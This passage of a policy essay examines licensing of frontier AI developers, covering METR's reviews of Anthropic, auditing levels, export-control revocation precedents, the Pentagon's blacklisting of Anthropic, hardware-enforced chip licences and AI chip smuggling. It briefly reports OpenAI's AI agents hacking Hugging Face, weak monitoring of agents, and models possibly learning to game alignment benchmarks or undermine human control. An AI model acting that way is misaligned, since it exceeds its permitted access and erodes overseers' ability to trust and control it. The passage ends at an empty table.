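So outside review found something that readers of the public document could not have found, but they had to take much of the review on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's November work, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was measuring. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A government regulator could go further by reading the full version in confidence, as Illinois will let its auditors do.

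In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators who are experts, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

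Full independence is hard to achieve under these terms. METR discloses on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. It also needs the companies' consent to do this kind of work. A developer chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back after a bad report. A licensing law could change that by making evaluators' access a condition of keeping the licence.

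After a pilot assessment of several companies, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising for detecting misalignment than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. This supports one argument for company licences.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on what the developer's employees are willing to say. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

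OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

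Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and leaking an AI lab's secrets can be dangerous. But the researchers also said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had good grounds. An engineer who watched three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them apparently over his dealings with an evaluator, will probably be more guarded with the next evaluator.

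Export inspectors are less exposed to this problem because they can learn a lot from shipping records. In AI, many important facts are in people's heads, such as how seriously a team took a warning or why it skipped a test. An audit rule would therefore need to specify in advance what employees may tell an auditor, how they should handle secrets and who settles disputes. California's law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators as recipients.

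Monitoring has been a weak point too, and METR has found gaps in how OpenAI watched its own AI agents.

### Independent verification and its four levels

Independent verification means that someone other than the developer checks its claims about safety and security, using information the public can't see. Proposals differ on who should do it. Ball wants private organizations licensed by the government to do the checking. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which companies design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. They add that California still has to strengthen its capacity for such checks.

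*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, has the most detailed plan for private auditors. Its many contributors include Ball, Ramakrishnan and staff at METR, though not all endorse every claim. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because testing one component can mislead them about the rest.

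Audits vary greatly in how much they prove, so the plan grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit can support | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The best of existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | A fuller view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
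| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, METR's October review was near the bottom, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's document. The November assessment looks closer to AAL-2, because METR studied internal data and interviewed staff about a company-wide question. Even then, according to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. An auditor working at AAL-2 can catch carelessness, optimism and selective wording, but probably not a company that sets out to deceive it, so a licence that relied on today's audits would also rely on the developer's basic honesty.

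An audit, like a model approval, can go out of date within days. Under the plan, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an assumption stopped being true. They would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. British export officials do something similar on a smaller scale when they schedule visits according to risk and events such as a takeover.

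Financial ties and career moves could also compromise auditors' independence. If companies pay their auditors, they may shop around for a lenient one. The plan would therefore standardize contract terms, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. People already move from policy work to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie guide, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, is at OpenAI. A long waiting period would make auditors more independent but could shrink an already small pool of experts.

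The auditors would also need oversight, so the plan proposes a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

### Checking a company against its own rules

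Even if an auditor reports that a developer followed its safety framework perfectly, critics can reply that the developer wrote the framework and that a weak one is easy to follow.

Recent changes at Anthropic show why this objection is serious. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts criticism from Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinize AI companies. Calvin criticized the third version of Anthropic's framework for dropping the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that the company had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei answered that both changes were necessary for flexibility. The August *Risk Report* also records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

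Some of these changes may be sensible, because nobody knew the right thresholds when the companies first set them. But an auditor who only checks conduct against the current text would give a clean report both before and after a change.

That kind of audit is still useful. The British results show that many companies break terms they have accepted, and METR's reviews found a threshold that Anthropic may have crossed without saying so. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors also judge a company against the law and the industry's best practice, and choose their own tests. Under that plan, a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework and still get a bad report.

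In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have much to check companies against yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. The redactions in METR's November work show why that is difficult, since Anthropic thought most of the best evidence was too dangerous to share with competitors.

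Cotra's point is strongest for loss of control and weaker for much of what a compliance programme covers. An auditor can already judge whether a company limits access to its weights, logs what its AI agents do, investigates incidents promptly and gives its safety staff the power to stop a launch. Security professionals have standards for some of this, and checking the rest takes ordinary diligence. But an auditor can offer only an expert opinion on whether the next model will deceive its developer. An audit of the company is therefore better support for a licence that covers security and internal conduct than for one that lets the developer release any future model.

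A licence could also require a developer to get the regulator's consent before loosening its own rules. California only requires the developer to publish such a change afterwards. A British exporter with an open licence can rewrite its compliance manual whenever it likes, but it can't add a country to the licence that way.

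## Revocation: taking a blanket permission back

The heaviest response to a licensed developer that breaks its safety rules is to take its permission away, which a regulator can do in four ways. Revocation ends a permission before it expires. Suspension stops it for a while, usually until the holder fixes something. Refusal to renew lets it expire. Narrowing limits it to fewer products, customers or powers, as when the FAA stopped letting Boeing certify finished 737 MAX jets but left most of the company's delegated authority in place.

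To revoke a licence, officials have to make a decision and may have to defend it in court. If the licence has an expiry date, the holder has to apply again and show that it still qualifies.

### Why the threat has to be believable

When every sale needs its own licence, an official who starts to distrust a buyer can refuse the next application, blocking only that sale. Under a blanket licence, the holder may not apply again for years, so the official's main recourse is to withdraw the whole permission, which would also hurt the holder's customers, suppliers and staff. Withdrawal becomes harder as more people depend on the licence, and the holder knows this.

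A moderate penalty that officials will use can deter a developer better than a ruinous one they rarely impose. As an invented example, suppose a developer could gain $500 million by skipping a required safeguard, and the regulator has an even chance of noticing. Losing its licence would cost the developer $20 billion, but the regulator would revoke it in only one of every fifty cases it noticed. The expected loss is $200 million, so cheating is profitable. If the regulator instead froze the developer's new releases in four of every five cases it noticed, at a cost to the developer of $2 billion, the expected loss would be $800 million and cheating would no longer be profitable.

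British export officials usually respond to breaches with a warning letter and seldom suspend a licence. The American validated end-user (VEU) programme is a better test of revocation, because it has an eighteen-year history and the US government withdrew the authorization from some of its main users.

### The VEU programme's first recipients

The Commerce Department launched the VEU programme in June 2007 for companies in China. An ordinary licence goes to the American exporter, but VEU status belongs to the foreign buyer, so all of its American suppliers can ship approved items to it without applying for a licence.

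According to a 2008 GAO audit, a company seeking the status gave Commerce a list of the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them, and promised to accept visits from American officials. Commerce checked its ownership, compliance plan and licensing record, and asked the intelligence agencies about it. A committee from several departments then voted. Approval had to be unanimous, but a majority could revoke the status. On paper, this made the threat of revocation credible, because no single department could block it.

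Commerce approved the first five recipients in October 2007: Applied Materials China, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, National Semiconductor, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. Together they accounted for 18% of the value of licensed American trade with China in 2006. Officials did not visit any of them before approval, because they already knew the companies from years of licence applications.

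The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, objected to BHA, a joint venture that included Boeing and a Chinese state aircraft maker, and to Hua Hong NEC, which had a state electronics group behind it. The group's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program* restates its finding that the two were linked to weapons proliferators, to violators of American export controls and to China's military industry. The Department of Commerce defended its vetting in December 2008, in response to a newspaper article. According to its *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), companies with validated end-user (VEU) status went through a much more demanding review than applicants for an individual licence, and all five had a record of using American products commercially.

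These positions are compatible, since a company can use its own imports properly and still have a worrying parent company. The Wisconsin Project's evidence was about ownership and connections, and did not show that either company had diverted anything. The group found a similar problem with the next recipient, Aviza Technology China, which Commerce approved in April 2009. One of Aviza's five approved sites was a warehouse at the same address as a state company that had been under American sanctions until December 2008. The warehouse's owner said it had cut its ties with that company in 2005, yet at least 70 shipments reached the US in 2008 under the owner's old name, which included the state company's initials. Commerce had apparently vetted Aviza without establishing who else was using the building.

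In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List over its ties to the Chinese military. SMIC was not one of the two companies that the Wisconsin Project had singled out in 2007.

### Visits that officials could not make

Commerce said that visits to the approved companies were critical to the programme, but it had started the programme without agreeing with China on how the visits would work. In October 2007 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese entities to host foreign officials on export-control business without its permission. By the GAO audit in September 2008, American officials had only a draft procedure for choosing which companies to visit and no procedure for conducting the visits. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing did not know how a visit would be conducted.

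The department tried to use a 2004 inspection agreement as a stopgap. That required a statement from the Chinese government for each shipment, and one recipient told the auditors that some suppliers were still using their old licences to avoid the extra paperwork. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chip-making equipment or materials had received any of these goods under the programme. About 6% of American exports of chip-making equipment to China went through the programme, and the rest still used licences.

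Both problems weakened the threat of revocation. Officials who cannot inspect a company will struggle to find grounds for revoking its special status, and revocation does not hurt a company that has received nothing under that status.

GAO recommended suspending the programme until the United States and China agreed on visits. Commerce disagreed, but by December 2008 it was considering suspension as one option. China agreed to terms in January 2009, and Commerce then began the visits, according to GAO. The timing suggests that the prospect of suspension helped, since Chinese companies stood to lose a privilege and their government could fix the problem. The terms are classified, so outsiders can't tell how strong the inspections were.

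### From Chinese buyers to allied chip plants

The programme later became much more important to South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with factories in China. In October 2022 the US sharply restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China. It first gave Samsung and the memory-chip maker SK hynix one-year permission to keep supplying their plants there, and in 2023 the Biden administration gave them unusually broad VEU status. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, this status covered every item under the export regulations except certain equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had a similar status for its plant in Nanjing, but the US government never published it.

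In autumn 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres abroad that wanted large numbers of advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Framework, a broader set of rules, followed in January 2025. Under it, companies based in the US or a close ally could apply for a "universal" status covering sites in most of the world. Others could apply for a "national" status that covered one country and limited how much computing power they could install there. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that from 2026 the framework would have required extensive security at data centres that hosted controlled frontier models in its middle tier of countries.

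BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Companies that had prepared for the new status lost the chance to use it because a new administration disliked the policy, regardless of their own security.

### The removals of September 2025

On September 2, 2025, BIS published a rule removing three plants in China from the programme: Samsung's, SK hynix's, and a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought. TSMC announced that its Nanjing plant would lose its status too. The companies had until December 31, about four months, to get licences.

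The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) records that the review committee decided on the removals, but gives no reason for them and doesn't allege that any of the plants broke the terms of its authorization. Export law let the agency act without asking for comments first. In its press release, the agency called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", which fits the broad permissions of 2023 better than the programme itself, which dates from 2007.

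This was therefore more a change of policy than a punishment, and it weakens the case for blanket licences in a way that supporters rarely discuss. A company accepts audits, record-keeping and visits partly because good conduct protects its permission. If the government may withdraw the permission anyway, the company has less reason to accept these requirements.

The government also had reason to be lenient, because the plants belonged to companies from two close partners and make chips that many other industries need. BIS therefore announced that it intended to license what the existing plants needed to operate, but not what they would need to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. Although the plants lost their legal status, in practice the government had narrowed what they could do, which may have been the most it was willing to enforce.

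BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year from the three plants, roughly 3% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025. It estimated the extra burden at 495 hours, or about half an hour per form, not counting the much longer wait for an answer. Around the end of the year, the government replaced the old status with annual licences for Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. These keep the plants running and spare officials many separate decisions, but the companies must apply again every year.

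### Canada, 1999 to 2001

An earlier case ended better for the holders. For decades the US had let companies send most unclassified military goods and technical data to Canada without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department, which controls arms exports, narrowed the exemption after investigators found that people had used it to send American military items through Canada to other countries. Firms on both sides of the border had built supply chains around the exemption, and many now needed licences for routine shipments.

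Canada responded by tightening its law and setting up a programme that requires firms handling controlled goods to register and undergo security screening. The US restored most of the exemption in 2001.

The withdrawal worked as discipline because American officials objected to weak controls on who handled the goods in Canada, which the Canadian government could strengthen. Samsung could not fix the problem in 2025, because the objection was to a foreign-owned plant in China having open access to American equipment at all. A regulator that suspends an AI company's licence should be able to say what the company must do to get it back. Anthropic had no published test to meet after the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026.

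Narrowing the permission was also easier to use than withdrawing it completely, because some trade could continue while the governments negotiated. But innocent exporters still bore the consequences for two years, a long time for anyone who can't wait out a dispute.

### Notice and expiry dates

Notice gives customers time to adjust, but it also gives a dishonest holder time to exploit the permission. Four months' notice was reasonable for a chip plant that officials did not suspect of anything, but it would be far too long for a developer whose weights were being stolen. A licensing law could set a standard notice period and allow immediate suspension only when officials can identify a danger that would arise during that period.

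Expiry dates reduce the need for revocation. VEU status had no fixed end, so officials had to take it away from companies that relied on it. They can let an annual licence lapse, which makes the threat of losing it more believable, but renewal also gives them a yearly opportunity to demand something unrelated to safety. Customers may also hesitate to sign a three-year contract with a developer whose licence lasts one year. A term of four or five years, as is common for export licences, may be a better compromise for AI companies, with shorter terms for new or poorly rated developers.

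Federal law would weaken the effect of an expiry date anyway. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies work, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a renewal application filed on time. The Act also requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency withdraws a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Congress exempted export controls from these rules, which helps explain why BIS could remove the chip plants so easily. The rules would apply to a domestic AI licence unless Congress exempted it too.

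### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic when the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation was based on a judgement about the company and affected all its models. It did not withdraw a licence, because Anthropic did not need one and could still sell to the public.

The dispute was over Anthropic's contracts, which banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials knew about these limits when they gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. They had also awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

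On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused.

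On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude on February 27, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the next week. The Defense Department, which had raised the original concern, gave itself up to six months to stop using it. On March 4 the department's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model.

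This failed to change the company's conduct. The government carried out its threat, the company kept its two limits, and officials still wanted the product. A regulator licensing the few frontier companies would often be in the same position, because the government is also one of their largest potential customers.

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and courts have disagreed about them.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
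|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic | September 25, 2026: for the government, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect after the Washington decision | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending in November |

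In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she also struck down the broader orders to agencies and contractors. The majority in the Washington case saw a contract dispute and held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion's reasoning that the risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that an openly stated contract term now counts as manipulation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain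 risk* (2026).

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority feared overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. That is a serious concern and a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to buy Claude for its own accounting.

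On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

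### A hearing before or after

The courts also disagreed about when a company should get to respond. Lin held that, without a real emergency, the government had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. She cited a recent appeals ruling about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That ruling requires officials to disclose the unclassified material they rely on and accept at least a written reply.

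A hearing would have been useful, because Anthropic could probably have corrected the department's mistake in a single letter. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim that it could.

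The Washington court accepted a hearing held after the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court found the missing notice had done no harm, because the department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The court also thought the department needed to move quickly. But an agency that could keep using Claude for up to 180 days could surely have waited two weeks for a reply. An official who has already announced a decision, and called it final on social media, is also less likely to change his mind.

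The safest course for a licensing law is to require a hearing before revocation, but allow a short emergency suspension with a hearing soon after it starts. The law should also tie revocation to a breach of the licence's conditions. By the end of the San Francisco case, the government's only argument specific to Anthropic was that it could not trust the company. A company licence is supposed to certify that the holder can be trusted, so an official who could revoke one merely by declaring that trust was gone would have almost unlimited power over the holder. In its request for rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

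### Who pays when a company loses its licence

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, at their full extent, would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. In April, the appeals court refused to pause the designation and called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to a single private company. Withdrawing a developer's licence to operate would also harm its customers. Every hospital, bank and software firm that had built on its models would lose them at once, including models that nobody thought were dangerous.

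Few regulators would do that to a leading developer, and the developer would know it. A company licence therefore needs smaller penalties to be an effective deterrent. The regulator could require outside approval for the company's next model, bar the company from riskier markets such as cybersecurity, or forbid it to train anything larger until it has repaired its security. Existing customers would keep the models they already use. The regulator would reserve full revocation for a company that lies to it or cannot control its own systems, and would give customers whose use is safe a wind-down period.

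The exception is when the company's existing model is the danger. Letting customers keep it then defeats the purpose, so the regulator has to act against that model. Model approval works better than a developer license here, because officials can withdraw it without affecting the rest of the business.

### What a regulator can switch off

Whether a withdrawal works at all depends on where the weights are.

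A developer that keeps a model's weights on servers it controls can stop everyone's access within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 at the start of the 18-day restriction. The regulator deals with one company and can easily check whether it has complied. Revoking permission for a hosted model is therefore technically simple, though officials may still be reluctant because customers would suddenly lose access.

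Some customers run a copy of a model in an environment that the developer does not control. The Defense Department ran Claude this way, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or see what the department typed into it. If a regulator revoked Anthropic's licence, it would have to order the cloud provider or the customer to delete the copy. This is feasible if the regulator knows who has a copy, so a licence that allows such installations should require the developer to keep a register of them and get each customer's agreement to delete the weights on demand.

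If a model is available for public download, the regulator can order the developer to take the files down and can press large websites and cloud companies to stop offering them. This would inconvenience an ordinary business but would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Losing its licence would still stop the developer from legally publishing its next model, so the threat has some force with a company that plans further releases. It has very little force with a company that is closing down or already expects to lose its licence, and such a company might even rush to publish.

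### Licences that expire inside the chip

Some researchers want to build the expiry date into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues, in work commissioned by the British research-funding agency ARIA, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that monitors everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could enforce rules and prove facts about the AI chip's work to an outsider without revealing the details, such as that a training run stayed under a certain amount of computation.

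One possible rule would require the chip to hold an unexpired operating licence before running certain computations, for example those above a set size. Another would have the guarantee processor block the chip if the owner did not install new firmware every three months or so. If someone broke into the enclosure, the guarantee processor would wipe its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

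Such a licence would expire by default, so officials would not have to send inspectors, seize equipment or persuade a foreign ministry to let them in. Needing that ministry's permission was the weak point of the early VEU programme. The threat of losing the licence would also be credible to a holder that ignores fines and court orders. The same design could help with copies of a model outside the developer's control. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, which would let the customer use the model in private but not copy it elsewhere. If those chips also needed a current licence, the regulator could in effect recall the model.

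None of this is ready. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but they acknowledge that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to resist a determined government, which is much harder than resisting an ordinary thief. Petrie and colleagues expect the scheme to govern only frontier AI, since it would not affect AI chips already in use without it or models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

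Such chips would also concentrate a lot of power in whoever issues the licences. If they had been in place in February 2026, an official angry with Anthropic might have been able to stop its computers without waiting for a court. Petrie and colleagues would let different groups, from the chip's owner to several states acting together, hold the power to change the rules. They also consider guaranteeing that some kinds of work could never be forbidden.

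An expiring licence can also cut off people who have done nothing wrong. The US government shut down for 43 days in 2025. If every chip had needed a new government update every 90 days, with due dates spread evenly, a shutdown of that length would have stopped almost half of them, unless there had been a grace period or someone outside the government could have issued the updates.

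## Diversion: when permitted technology reaches forbidden users

Diversion occurs when a permitted item goes to a user, place or purpose that the permission does not cover. The first sale usually looks lawful, and the breach comes later, when the buyer ships the goods on or lets somebody else use them. Withdrawing the permission helps only if officials learn of the breach, and they often lose track of goods after delivery.

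Advanced AI chips provide the best recent evidence on diversion. Very few companies design them, and the US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, so sellers and officials should be better able to prevent diversion of these chips than of other technologies. Yet a smuggled chip can sell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

### Four routes

The simplest way to divert goods is to lie about who will use them. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users in deals worth about $390 million (Fortune, 2025). Other buyers give their real names but raise other doubts. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had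 links to a fund on the department's own blacklist. That doesn't prove that anyone diverted the chips, but if the report is right, officials reviewing an individual sale missed something that a visit to the buyer's office might have revealed.

Resale through a third country exploits gaps between national rules. Until November 2026, an American company could normally sell advanced chips to a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand without a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. A smuggler therefore needed only a local front company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

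Customs records point to a much larger trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how countries record trade. Importing countries generally record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so two countries' figures for the same trade seldom match.

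A buyer can also use an affiliate, a company under the same ownership in a place subject to looser export rules. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a sale to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese needs a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for about 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap. Exporters who were unsure whether the rule existed are unlikely to have enforced it.

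The last route is to use the equipment without moving it. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Customers can also rent the chips over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. So remote use counted as diversion only if the terms of a permission prohibited it, which was unusual.

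BIS changed that on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after the sale, and existing data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

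The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The exemption amounts to trusting companies because of their nationality, and it depends on exporters finding out who really owns the buyer.

### How many chips

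The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its central estimate is that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways and blended the results. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that auditors could not find. Epoch AI lowered that count to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000.

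The second method starts from the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the probable number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by a plausible range for each dealer's yearly sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. They then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got about 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring, but their ranges are so wide that it would have been surprising if they had not overlapped.

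The weakest step is the allowance for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are not obviously similar to chip smuggling. If all 300,000 known chips were smuggled, an 80% detection rate would imply a total of 375,000, and a 10% rate would imply 3 million.

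Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, account for about nine-tenths of the total in Epoch AI's list of known cases, and the evidence on Megaspeed has changed since April. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald also cites an allegation that other Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China with a Megaspeed executive's help, though some of those chips may already be counted in the list. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that few or none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, but the disputed Megaspeed case still makes up about 40% of its total.

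Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers described implied around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, a figure CNAS called patchy and probably unreliable. Its full estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for its model of the black market.

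None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The share is very uncertain, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far too large to be explained by a few students smuggling chips in suitcases.

### The cases in court

| Case | Size | Alleged method | Outcome |
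|---|---|---|---|
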